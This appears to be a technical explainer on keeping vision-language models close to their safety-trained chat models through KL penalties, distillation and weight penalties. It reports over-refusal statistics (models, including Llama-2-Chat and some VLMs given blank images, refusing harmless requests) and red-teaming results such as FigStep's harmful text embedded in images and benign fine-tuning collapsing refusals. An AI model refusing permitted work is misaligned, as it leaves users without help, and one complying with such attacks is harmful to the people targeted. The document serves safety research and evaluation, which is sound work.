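# Keeping a vision-language model close to its aligned text model: KL penalties, self-distillation and weight penalties

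## From aligned chat model to vision-language model

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text. Developers usually build one from an existing language model, often a chat model whose safety training makes it refuse harmful requests. They attach an image encoder and train the combination further on images paired with text. This vision-language training teaches the model to answer questions about images, but it can also weaken the original chat model's refusals, lower its scores in mathematics and general knowledge, or do both.

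Anchoring, one family of remedies, adds a term to the training objective that keeps the new model close to the original chat model. The methods differ mainly in how they define "close", and that definition depends on which weights training changes and what it rewards.

### Three parts, two stages

The usual example is LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. It joins an image encoder to a language model through a small connector. The encoder is CLIP, a network already trained to match pictures with captions, and it turns an image into a grid of feature vectors. The language model is Vicuna, an open chat model that takes one vector, called a word embedding, for each token (a word or piece of a word). In LLaVA, the connector is a single matrix that multiplies each image feature to produce a vector as long as a word embedding. The language model then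 processes the vectors from the image and the user's text as one sequence, using the same layers for both.

Stage 1 trains only the connector. Liu and colleagues gave the frozen language model images from 595,000 image-caption pairs, asked for a brief description of each, and trained the connector to make the model more likely to produce the caption. They compare this to training a tokenizer for images. Stage 2 trains the connector and the whole language model on 158,000 conversations, descriptions and reasoning questions about images, which a text-only GPT-4 wrote from captions and object positions. The image encoder stays frozen in both stages.

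The recipe takes little compute, which must be part of its appeal to researchers. For LLaVA-1.5, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the matrix with a two-layer network and used 558,000 examples in stage 1 and 665,000 in stage 2. Training the larger version took about a day on eight GPUs. Other papers vary stage 2. *Deep Pre-Alignment for VLMs* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trains the entire model end to end in that stage, while *SVIT* (2023), which builds on LLaVA, updates either all of the language model's weights or only a small addition to them.

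Any damage to text-only behavior has to come from stage 2. Stage 1 changes no weights in the language model, and a prompt without an image never passes through the connector, so the answers to text-only prompts stay the same. Yu and colleagues' measurements of language ability match this. They built small VLMs on a 0.6-billion-parameter language model and averaged the scores on three text benchmarks. The average was 40.2 both before training and after stage 1. It fell to 30.8 after stage 2 with 10,000 examples and to 22.8 with a million, so one hundredth of the data was enough to cause more than half of the loss.

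Stage 1 gives no such guarantee for requests that contain images. The language model's weights are unchanged, but its safety training never covered this kind of input.

### What the training rewards

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. After "The bus in the picture is", a VLM might give "red" a probability of 0.6 and "blue" 0.2, with the remaining 0.2 spread over tens of thousands of other tokens. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the image, the question and the earlier tokens.

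Training compares these probabilities with a written answer from the dataset. The loss at each position is the cross-entropy, which here is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct next token. If "red" is correct and had probability 0.6, the loss is about 0.5; at probability 0.01, it is about 4.6. LLaVA's training adds up this loss over the answer tokens only. The optimizer then adjusts the trainable weights slightly to lower the loss and moves on to the next batch.

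Cross-entropy on image questions has no term for other prompts. If an update that makes "red" more likely in the bus example also makes "Sure" more likely after a request for malware, the training loss does not penalize the second change. Anchoring the model to its aligned text model discourages such changes.

### How harmless data can weaken refusals

Before releasing a chat model, developers typically train it toward the answers people prefer, using reinforcement learning from human feedback or direct preference optimization. After a harmful request, this training makes the opening words of a refusal likely and those of a compliant answer unlikely. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists reasons researchers have proposed for the fragility of safety training, including that it acts mostly on the first few tokens of an answer and on a sparse set of weights.

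In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe safety training as a kind of routing that connects a model's pretrained representations of harmful content to refusal without removing those representations. They fine-tuned text-only chat models on 100 harmless examples. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, rose from almost zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%.

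Guo and colleagues found that the refusal signal remained after fine-tuning. When they decoded a fine-tuned model's intermediate layers into words, the score for refusal words still rose through the later layers, but the score for compliant words now rose earlier and ended higher. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase cut the attack success rate by 50% without changing the weights. This is encouraging for anchoring, since a method may only need to preserve the balance between two signals that both remain after fine-tuning.

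It is less clear why harmless examples upset the balance. One common explanation is that a few outlying examples have gradients that conflict with safety. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on high-conflict, low-conflict and randomly chosen examples, and all three broke safety to a similar degree. The collapse therefore does not require conflict, though conflict may be enough to cause it. Guo and colleagues point instead to curvature, which measures how sharply the model's refusals respond to small changes in weights. After harmless fine-tuning, the peak curvature for refusals in one block of the final layer had grown by a factor of 11.2, compared with 1.2 for science answers.

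*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers another explanation, in which the first updates barely move the weights in the directions that matter for safety, but gradient descent later curves toward those directions. If so, a method that identifies the directions once, at the start, and avoids them would fail later in training, and a penalty that acts at every step seems the better choice. Neither paper's evidence comes from vision-language training, so both explanations are hypotheses for VLMs.

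The effect does carry over. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, ran LLaVA's data through a text safety classifier and a detector for unsafe images, and removed everything either one flagged. They then trained Llama-2-Chat, a model with thorough safety training, on the remainder. Its attack success rate on text-only requests still rose from about a tenth to over half, so filtering the data more carefully does not prevent the loss of safety.

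The general name for this kind of loss is catastrophic forgetting. *Keeping Yourself is Important in Downstream Tuning Multimodal Large Language Model*, a survey by Huang, Liang and colleagues (2025), defines it as a fall in performance on earlier training data after tuning on something new. *WINGS* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "text-only forgetting" for the loss of ability on prompts without images.

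Safety and language ability need not fall together, so a good result on one is weak evidence about the other. Lee and colleagues found that their model did about as well as the original on a test of general helpfulness, even though its refusals fell sharply. Yu and colleagues found a steep loss of language ability, with a 4-billion-parameter model's score on a set of mathematics problems falling from 84.8 to 36.4 after ordinary vision-language training. The two teams used different models and data, and some losses that show up on hard mathematics problems may not show up on a helpfulness test.

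Some lost ability is hidden rather than erased, like the refusals in Guo and colleagues' models. *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) started from finished VLMs and taught them narrow skills one after another. Training on counting made number words more likely even when the task was to describe a picture, and scores on unrelated image benchmarks fell as this bias grew. Some of the lost performance came back when the next skill had a different answer format. The paper tested multimodal ability but not safety. Its results suggest that much forgetting is a shift in output probabilities, which a training penalty can measure directly.

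### Where a model can be held

The standard measure of such a shift is the KL divergence. It tells how far one probability distribution lies from another. For two distributions P and Q over the next token,

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) ),

where the sum runs over every token y in the vocabulary. In words: take the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities for each token, then average these logarithms, giving each token the weight it has under P. The result is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Swapping P and Q generally changes it, so the direction matters. Forward KL puts the reference model first, KL(reference || new model), and reverse KL puts the new model first. The reference model is the frozen model from which a penalty measures distance, in most of this work the original chat model.

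Anchoring can constrain a model's next-token probabilities, its written answers or its weights. To constrain the probabilities, the trainer runs the reference model and the new model on the same prompts and adds the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities to the loss. Constraining the written answers is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher. In self-distillation, the teacher is an earlier copy of the student, or the student itself given a different input, and the student trains to reproduce the teacher's answers or probabilities. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores each token. To constrain the weights, the trainer can use L2-SP, a penalty on the squared distance between the new weights and the starting weights.

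A weight penalty needs no prompts, but it penalizes every change to the weights, including changes unrelated to refusals. Penalties on outputs and answers constrain the model's behavior instead of its weights, but they do so directly only on the prompts the trainer included. Without an additional mechanism, a text-only reference model also cannot supply probabilities for a prompt whose meaning depends on an image.

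Three other techniques limit the same losses without adding a term to the loss.

LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, the product of two thin matrices, which limits how training can change the model. In Guo and colleagues' text-only experiments, LoRA made the early collapse in safety less severe, but it protected less as the amount of fine-tuning data grew.

Freezing weights means leaving them unchanged during training. Developers of early VLMs froze the whole language model, which preserved its language skills. But Lee and colleagues recount that these VLMs did not perform well on multimodal tasks, and developers began training the language model too.

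Weight merging combines the weights of two or more models after training, for example by averaging them. Lee and colleagues used it to combine a model with strong safety and a model with strong multimodal skills.

### Models with no text original

All the anchoring methods above need an aligned text model to measure from. Some developers now train a single model on images and text from the start, an approach known as native multimodal pre-training, and such a model has no text-only original. Anchoring it to an earlier chat model is impossible because there was none. (Once it has had safety training of its own, it could serve as the reference for later fine-tuning, but that is a different problem.)

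Native models also seem to need less protection, at least for language ability. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, trained models of six sizes on 250 billion text tokens plus zero to 75 billion tokens of image-text data. The largest models, with 3 billion active parameters, averaged 44.77 over 16 text benchmarks when trained without images and between 45.21 and 46.03 when trained with them. But mixed training needed an estimated 4.7% to 16.9% more total computation to reach the same loss on pure text, depending on the share of image-text data.

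In *More Than Seeing*, an overlapping team (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) then isolated the effect of the images. They trained matched pairs of models on identical text, but replaced every image with blank padding for one model in each pair. The paired models' losses on pure text differed by at most slightly over 0.1%, and their average language scores stayed close.

So training on images does not by itself reduce a model's language ability, provided that the training data includes plenty of text throughout. The problem with the LLaVA recipe more likely comes from training a finished model on a narrow new dataset. That recipe, which joins a trained language model to an image encoder, is still the dominant one, according to the scaling study. Neither study of native training measured safety, and neither could have shown a loss of refusals, because the models were base models with no safety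 training yet.

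## Measuring how much safety and language ability the training removes

Before choosing an anchoring method, a developer needs to know how much safety and language ability ordinary vision-language training removes. The developer can measure this by scoring the original chat model, training a VLM from it without anchoring, and scoring that VLM on the same prompts with the same settings. An anchoring method then has to improve on the unanchored VLM's scores.

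### Seven measurements

No single test covers the whole loss, but these seven measurements cover most of it.

| Measurement | Example test sets | Score | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in text alone | AdvBench, SorryBench | ASR | Safety |
| The same requests with a blank or unrelated image | VISAFE-EVAL | Change from text alone | Safety |
| Harmful content carried by the image | FigStep, VLGuard | ASR | Safety |
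| Harmless requests that look harmful | XSTest, OR-Bench | Refusal rate | Over-refusal |
| Text benchmarks | MMLU, GSM8K | Accuracy | Language ability |
| Visual benchmarks | MMBench, SEEDBench | Accuracy | The skill the training is for |
| KL divergence per token from the original chat model | Any text prompts | Average KL | Change in outputs |

The chat model can't accept images, so only the text tests apply to it. For requests with images, the closest available baseline is the model at the end of stage 1. Without that baseline, a high ASR on images could mean either that training removed the refusals or that the refusals never covered images.

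FigStep tests the image channel by writing the harmful instruction as text inside a picture. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) built VLGuard to cover more kinds of failure in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*. Its test set has 558 harmless and 442 harmful images, covering privacy, risky behavior, deception and hateful speech. Each harmless image comes with one harmless and one harmful instruction, and each harmful image comes with a single instruction. VLGuard gives a VLM separate scores for obeying harmful instructions about harmless images and for failing to recognize harmful images. Developers who train on VLGuard's separate training set of 2,000 images should also test safety on another dataset.

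The table includes a row on harmless requests because a model that refuses everything has a perfect ASR of zero. XSTest contains 250 harmless questions with alarming wording, such as how to kill a Python process, alongside 200 harmful ones.

### Before-and-after tests from 2024

Lee and colleagues made the fullest comparison so far. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat on filtered LLaVA data and later repeated the experiment with Vicuna. To judge whether each attack had succeeded, they used Llama Guard 3, a classifier that labels answers as safe or unsafe.

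| Score (%) | Llama-2-Chat | After training | Vicuna | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, text only | 10.4 | 54.4 | 11.6 | 58.7 |
| ASR, with images | – | 96.2 | – | 97.3 |
| Harmless prompts refused | 68.0 | 19.6 | 27.3 | 25.3 |

The rise in attack success rate (ASR) on text prompts is the direct evidence that training removed safety, but its size depends a good deal on the prompts. Llama-2-Chat's ASR rose from 6.5% to 26.2% on SorryBench and from 10.9% to 58.1% on WildJailbreak, a set built around attempts to get past refusals. WildJailbreak has nearly nine tenths of the weight in the reported averages. The 96.2% ASR with images is alarmingly high, but it doesn't measure a loss because there is no starting value to compare it with.

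Training hardly changed language ability. Llama-2-Chat averaged 51.4 over seven text benchmarks both before and after. However, it was already weak at mathematics, so it had little ability to lose there. Its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell from 17.8 to 16.3. Yu and colleagues' model lost much more, but it had started with a far higher score on the test used for it.

The last row of the table shows that Llama-2-Chat refused two thirds of the harmless prompts before training and one fifth after. Some of the rise in ASR may therefore come from the model becoming more willing to answer any prompt, which is an improvement for the harmless ones. A rough measure of how well a model tells harmful and harmless prompts apart is the share of harmful prompts that did not get an unsafe answer minus the share of harmless prompts that the model refused. A model that always tells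 them apart scores 100, and one that treats them alike scores about zero. Llama-2-Chat goes from 22 to 26, so by this measure it was no worse at telling them apart after training. Vicuna goes from 61 to 16, losing most of its selectivity, while its refusals of harmless prompts barely changed.

The calculation is only suggestive, because the harmful and harmless prompts come from different benchmarks and were scored by different methods. But the Llama-2-Chat result fits with work on text-only models. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on harmless instructions and found that its internal activations still separated harmful from harmless prompts, but its general tendency to comply had increased.

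An anchoring penalty that perfectly reproduced Llama-2-Chat's behavior would also bring back its refusals of harmless questions. A developer should therefore check how often the original model refuses such questions before anchoring another model to it.

Zong and colleagues had compared Vicuna with the finished LLaVA-1.5 earlier the same year. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of refusals. For the 7-billion-parameter models, ASR on AdvBench's plain harmful instructions rose only from 3.3% to 6.5%. On XSTest's harmful questions it rose from 9.5% to 26.5%, and refusals of the harmless ones fell from 26% to 8.8%. The gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless questions stayed at about 65 points, which again looks like a general increase in compliance. Language ability also fell, with the average score on MMLU (broad knowledge) and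 AlpacaEval (instruction-following) dropping from 55.5 to 49.0.

Zong and colleagues also found that LoRA reduced safety more than full fine-tuning did. The LoRA version's ASR was 10.6% on AdvBench and 31% on XSTest's harmful questions. This is surprising because LoRA changes the model less, and Guo and colleagues' text-only experiments suggested the opposite. Zong and colleagues traced most of the difference to LLaVA's training data, in which Llama Guard flagged 247 examples as unsafe. Without those examples, the LoRA and full versions had almost the same ASR on AdvBench (6.0% and 5.8%). They attribute the original gap to LoRA learning more readily from a small set of harmful examples. Both models trained on the cleaned data were still less safe than Vicuna, so the flagged examples account for only part of the loss.

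Differences within one team's results are much safer to use than comparisons between these two teams' refusal rates. Zong and colleagues' XSTest scores imply that LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 8.8% of harmless prompts, while Lee and colleagues report 25.3% for the same model. For Llama-2-Chat, the figures are 31.6% and 68%. The system prompt and the scoring method can both change the refusal rate, and Lee and colleagues describe their refusal scoring as keyword matching in one place and as GPT-4's judgment in another.

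Human labels show the same pattern as the automatic ones. *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (Pantazopoulos, Parekh et al., 2024) compared LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL-Chat and InternLM-XComposer2 with the chat models they were built on, using 1,800 hand-labeled answers. All three VLMs gave harmful answers more often. LLaVA's rate was 6 points above Vicuna's on plain questions and 27.5 points above with jailbreak prompts, which are written to defeat refusals. There were only 40 questions, so 6 points amounts to a couple of questions. More seriously, the VLMs always received an image, blank or relevant, and the chat models never did, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of attaching an image.

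### Current open models

The models in those tests date from 2023 or early 2024. More recent open models refuse far more often. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten of these newer models in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* They used VISAFE-EVAL, which crosses 472 harmful intents with eight image conditions and three kinds of question: a direct harmful request, an unrelated harmless request, and a neutral template that asks for the steps of whatever activity the image shows.

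The models refused direct harmful requests in text alone between 79.2% (GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking) and 99.6% (Qwen3.5-9B) of the time. Adding a harmful image usually changed little, though it lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate from 90.7% to 76.9%. The models differed much more when only the image was harmful. With the neutral template and a harmful photograph or generated picture, Qwen3.5-9B refused 93.4% of the time and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking 10.4%. Testing only direct requests would miss most of that difference.

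Some models refused far more harmless requests when a harmful picture was attached. Without an image, none of the ten models refused more than 6.1% of these requests. With a harmful picture, Qwen3-VL-2B refused 41.6% and Qwen3-VL-8B refused 25.4%. Whether these refusals are wrong is debatable, but the requests were harmless and unrelated to the picture.

These scores measure how safe the finished models are, but not how much safety vision-language training removed, because Li and colleagues did not score the language models from which six of the ten were built. A developer can also add safety training after training on images, which would hide an earlier loss.

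The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) gives a cleaner comparison of language ability. It compares models of equal size pretrained on text alone, on images, and on a mixture of modalities, and reports no loss when the mixing began early in pretraining. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' studies of native models.

Text tests alone can also understate a loss of safety. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, an open VLM, on harmful data from a narrow domain. After this training, its misalignment score was 70.7 on tests with images and 41.2 on text alone. The experiment deliberately damaged a finished VLM, so it is weak evidence about ordinary training, but it is a good reason to run both kinds of test.

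In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), 26 expert testers wrote 726 adversarial prompts, half of them text-only, for four widely deployed models. On average, the text-only prompts drew out more unsafe answers than the prompts with images.

### What an attached image does by itself

Adding a blank image to a request can change whether a model refuses it. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent models the same requests with and without a blank white image. For harmless prompts that look harmful, the image raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate from 12% to 63% and GPT-4o-mini's from 12% to 46%. Both models refused neutral instructions 2% of the time, with or without the image.

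The blank picture's effect on open models varies in size and direction. It raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals of borderline-harmless prompts by 28 to 32 points in three separate runs, from just over 50%. It made no significant difference to Qwen2.5-VL-7B or InternVL3-8B. It made Pixtral-12B less safe, raising ASR on harmful requests from 48% to 81%. LLaVA-1.5-7B also became less safe, by 39 points.

One explanation for the unsafe direction, from *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025), is that an image shifts the model's internal activations so that unsafe requests look safe.

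The LLaVA result casts some doubt on the size of the early losses. Pantazopoulos and colleagues used a larger LLaVA-1.5, but if it reacts to blank pictures in the same way, part of its gap from Vicuna came from the attached picture. The text-only comparisons by Lee and colleagues and by Zong and colleagues do not have this problem.

A blank image can also change how often a model refuses, so it is not a neutral substitute for having no image. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused harmless prompts 22 percentage points more often with a black canvas than with a white one of the same size. Qwen3-VL-8B refused them 16 points more often with a large blank canvas than with a small one. Adding the same number of tokens as filler text did not raise refusals, so input length does not explain the effect.

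Zhang and colleagues' procedure is easy to copy. They kept the text identical in every condition and collected all conditions in one run. The single run matters because the models' answers varied between runs even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. They then compared results prompt by prompt, using a statistical test that counts only the prompts the model refused in one condition and answered in the other.

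A test of anchoring should first compare the chat model and the VLM on text-only prompts, which isolates the effect of the training. It should then give the VLM the same prompts with one fixed, unrelated picture, which isolates the effect of attaching an image. If a method improves safety only when the picture is attached, the developer should check the over-refusal score, since the VLM may simply be refusing more requests that include a picture.

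### Comparing methods at equal ability

If the anchoring penalty is strong enough, the language model stays at its starting point, so it keeps its text refusals but learns little about images. With a weak penalty, it learns more about images but loses more of its refusals. A safety score is therefore hard to interpret without the same model's score on visual tasks.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) make this argument for text-only fine-tuning in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They trained four chat models with ordinary LoRA and with SafeLoRA, which adjusts the finished update to bring it closer to the weight changes made by alignment training. The results for Llama-3.1-8B depended greatly on the choice of setting.

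| Training task and method | Task accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, before training | 45.9 | 5.1 |
| GSM8K, LoRA | 68.5 | 6.9 |
| GSM8K, SafeLoRA, safest setting | 49.7 | 2.5 |
| GSM8K, SafeLoRA, most accurate setting | 67.8 | 3.2 |
| Science questions, before training | 48.1 | 5.1 |
| Science questions, LoRA | 74.1 | 3.6 |
| Science questions, SafeLoRA, most accurate setting | 69.9 | 6.7 |

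On the mathematics task, the model learns almost nothing with SafeLoRA's safest setting, so the fair comparison with LoRA uses SafeLoRA's most accurate setting. That setting halves LoRA's rate of harmful answers at nearly equal accuracy. On the science task, SafeLoRA's most accurate setting is less accurate than LoRA and gives harmful answers more often. A paper that reported one setting on one task could therefore have found SafeLoRA either better or worse than LoRA without misreporting anything.

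For VLMs, one could match the methods by setting a target score on a visual benchmark, adjusting each method's strength until its model reaches the target, and then comparing ASR, over-refusal and text scores. Plotting safety against visual accuracy over a range of strengths is better, because two methods' curves can cross.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that lost ability can be mistaken for lost safety. After training on multiple-choice science questions, Qwen-3-4B answered many harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard labeled many of these meaningless answers unsafe, and the measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27% to 48.7%. Visual question datasets often have very short answers too, so training on them could cause the same problem in a VLM. Lee and colleagues also used Llama Guard 3 as the judge in their experiments. Their model's text scores stayed steady, so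 a general collapse into nonsense is unlikely, but reading a sample of the answers would be a useful check for anyone repeating the test.

Whether training appears to make a model more or less safe can depend on the test prompts. After mathematics training, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer on SorryBench but less safe on another set of harmful requests. Using two safety benchmarks and two judges is inexpensive compared with training the model.

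### Distance in output probabilities

The last measurement, KL divergence per token, is the average divergence between the chat model and the VLM over all positions in an answer, and it can be computed without a judge.

There is decent evidence that forward KL from the starting model tracks forgetting of general ability. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter text model on mathematics, science and tool use, using both supervised and reinforcement learning with many settings. They measured KL on the new task's prompts, and forgetting as the drop on six unrelated benchmarks. A curve fitted to KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, and 96% in a small image-classification experiment where they could train to convergence. The size of the weight changes did not consistently predict forgetting, which supports measuring outputs.

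*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a looser relationship. Across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL and the loss on other tasks was 0.52, and among the supervised methods a larger KL did not always come with more forgetting. KL is therefore a useful early warning during training, but confirming any forgetting still requires the benchmarks.

A developer can measure a VLM's KL divergence from the chat model only on text prompts, and the changes they can detect this way depend on which prompts they choose.

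Averaging KL over whole answers can hide a large change in refusals. Suppose the original model begins its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 95% of the time, and the VLM does so 40% of the time. If there are only two possible first tokens, one that starts a refusal and one that doesn't, the forward KL at the first token is about 0.70. If the other 199 tokens of the answer have identical probabilities under both models, the average is 0.0035, which looks like no change. KL on harmful prompts therefore needs its own line in the results, with the first few tokens reported separately.

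## Writing the KL penalty on output probabilities

The average KL divergence between the chat model and the VLM can be part of the training objective as well as a measurement. The full loss is

L = CE(image answers) + λ · (1/T) Σₜ KL( reference || new model ) at position t.

CE is the cross-entropy loss on the image task. The sum runs over T token positions in a set of texts that the trainer chooses, and λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the image-task loss. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary vision-language training. The penalty here uses forward KL.

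*Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (Colasurdo, Slobozhan et al., 2026) uses a loss of this form with reverse KL. Its model, Janus-Pro-7B, both answers questions about images and generates images.

### One training step

1. Run the new model on a batch of images and questions, and compute the cross-entropy on the answers.
2. Run the new model on a batch of anchoring texts, each a prompt with an answer already written, and keep its probabilities at every answer position.
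3. Run the reference model on the same texts, with gradients turned off.
4. Compute the KL divergence at each position, average it, multiply by λ and add the result to the cross-entropy.
5. Backpropagate through the new model only, and update its trainable weights.

The anchoring texts need written answers because the comparison only makes sense if both models predict the next token after the same earlier tokens.

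With LoRA, step 3 needs no second model. The original weights are still in memory, so the trainer switches off the adapter (the small trained addition) and runs the same network again. Colasurdo and colleagues report that this takes about twice the forward computation. Full fine-tuning changes the original weights, so the trainer has to keep a frozen copy, which takes 14 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight. If the texts are fixed, the trainer can instead run the reference model on them once before training and store its outputs.

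Switching the adapter off gives the original chat model only if the trainer attached the adapter to that model. If the trainer attached it to a finished VLM, the reference is that VLM, which may already have lost some of the chat model's behavior. Training the connector in full doesn't change the reference's outputs on text-only prompts, since these bypass the connector, but training the output layer in full would.

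The penalty can work even when it is much smaller than the image loss. Colasurdo and colleagues trained Janus-Pro to draw in an anime style after an earlier round of text training. Without a penalty on the text outputs, perplexity on general English (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose to 229.8. With a KL term on Wikipedia passages, it ended at 13.53, close to the untouched model's 13.71, and the model learned the style equally well. The KL term was about 300 times smaller than the image loss, but it was the only gradient the text outputs received. This result concerns language ability after training on image generation, so it is only indirect evidence about the LLaVA recipe and no evidence about refusals.

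### A worked example at the first token

Suppose a user sends a harmful request. The first token of the answer can be one that starts a refusal, "Sure", or anything else. Vision-language training has moved the model far from its reference model.

| | Refusal | "Sure" | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| New model's probability | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Gradient, forward KL | −0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
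| Gradient, reverse KL | −0.70 | 0.75 | −0.05 |

Forward KL is 0.90 log(0.90/0.30) + 0.05 log(0.05/0.60) + 0.05 log(0.05/0.10) = 0.83 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Reverse KL is 1.23 nats.

The gradients are with respect to the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. A negative entry means that a training step raises that token's score. Write p for the reference's probability of a token and q for the new model's. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, give the two formulas:

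- forward: q − p
- reverse: q · ( log(q/p) − KL(new model || reference) )

Forward KL changes each token's score in proportion to the gap between the two models' probabilities. In the example, reverse KL raises the score of "other" even though the new model already gives it twice the reference's probability. *LEAF-OPD* (2026) shows that reverse KL lowers a token's score only if the token's log-ratio is greater than the whole divergence. For "other" the log-ratio is 0.69, well below the divergence of 1.23. The probability of "Sure" is much further from the reference, so reverse KL corrects it first.

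The two directions differ much more at the extremes. If the damage is worse and the new model's probabilities are (0.01, 0.94, 0.05), the forward gradient on the refusal is −0.89, a strong pull back. The reverse gradient is only −0.07, because its formula multiplies by the new model's probability of refusing, which is now 0.01. Reverse KL therefore does little to restore a refusal that the model has nearly stopped giving.

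Reverse KL is better at catching a new bad habit early. Suppose the reference is very firm, with probabilities (0.95, 0.0001, 0.0499), and the new model has just begun to drift, to (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). "Sure" has become 500 times more likely. The forward gradient on "Sure" is only 0.05, because it equals the difference between the two probabilities. The reverse gradient is 0.30, six times as large.

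Forward KL penalizes the model most for giving low probability to text the reference would write, and reverse KL for writing text the reference almost never would. Distillation papers call these behaviors mode-covering and mode-seeking. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) warns that forward KL can make a small student spread its probabilities too thinly as it tries to cover everything its teacher might write. That should matter less in anchoring, where the language model is the same size as its reference and starts out identical to it.

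Because the two models start out identical, the choice of direction also matters less than the examples suggest. If the new model has moved from 0.90 to 0.88 on the refusal and from 0.05 to 0.07 on "Sure", both gradients are about (−0.02, 0.02, 0). A penalty strong enough to keep the model this close to the original gives nearly the same result in either direction. The choice matters once the model has drifted further, or when a trainer applies the penalty to a VLM that has already lost its refusals.

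The experimental evidence leans toward forward KL, though it comes from text models and measures task accuracy, not safety. Piskorz and colleagues distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama models into 1-billion-parameter ones on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning. Across the settings tested, the students' accuracy was 71% to 73% with forward KL and 35% to 72% with reverse KL. Reverse KL's log-ratio has no upper limit, which can produce sudden large updates, and its results got much worse when the team removed the usual cap on gradient size. *LEAF-OPD* also found forward KL better when the useful part of the teacher's signal was limited to the early tokens, which seems to be true of refusals.

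Forgetting, however, depended mostly on the learning rate. In Piskorz and colleagues' runs, average scores on unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at the higher one. Those runs used KL as the whole objective, not as a penalty added to another loss, but it still makes sense to tune the learning rate before comparing the two KL directions.

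### Temperature

Much distillation code divides the logits by a temperature τ before converting them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, so unlikely tokens count for more. At τ = 2, the reference in the first example becomes (0.68, 0.16, 0.16), the new model becomes (0.33, 0.47, 0.19), and forward KL falls from 0.83 to 0.28. The gradient also shrinks, so trainers often multiply the loss by τ² to compensate.

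If both models use the same temperature, the penalty is still zero only when their probabilities match. Some distillation recipes flatten only the teacher's distribution. *Let the Data Decide* (2026) optionally does this and describes leaving the student's temperature unchanged as standard practice in distillation on fixed texts. This would be a mistake for anchoring, because with a reference that refuses 90% of the time, the penalty would be lowest when the new model refuses only 68% of the time. The penalty itself would then push the new model to refuse less often than the reference. A temperature of 1 for both models is the natural default.

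### Keeping only the top tokens

Storing the reference model's probability for every token takes a lot of space, because a vocabulary can exceed 100,000 tokens. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, calculate that storing Qwen3-8B's full output takes 303,872 bytes per position, while storing only the 256 most likely tokens takes 1,536 bytes. Distillation pipelines therefore often keep only the k most likely tokens, with k between about 10 and 128 in the studies they list.

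The penalty then has to account for the remaining probability in some way. The options are easy to compare in the extreme case where we keep only the reference's most likely token, which in the first example is the refusal.

| Treatment of the other tokens | Forward KL | Refusal probability that minimizes it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them all | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Drop them and rescale both models to sum to 1 | 0 | Any |
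| Combine them into one "everything else" token | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Drop them and rescale only the reference | 1.20 | 1.00 |

Rescaling each model's kept probabilities to sum to 1 is common, but here it removes the penalty entirely. Both models give the one remaining token a probability of 1, so the loss is zero even though the refusal rate has fallen by two thirds. Khanbayov and Kurban prove more generally that when the reference alone determines which tokens to keep, the rescaled loss has zero gradient in the directions that move probability between the kept and dropped tokens without changing the ratios among the kept ones. In their example with 12 tokens and k = 4, the probability outside the kept set triples from 0.20 to 0.60 and the loss stays at zero.

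This contradicts *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026), which argues that rescaling stops a model from avoiding the penalty by moving probability out of the kept set. Without rescaling, according to *ResOPD* (2026), a truncated reverse KL can be lowest when about 63% of the student's probability lies outside the set. Rescaling removes this incentive to move probability out, but it doesn't pull the probability back.

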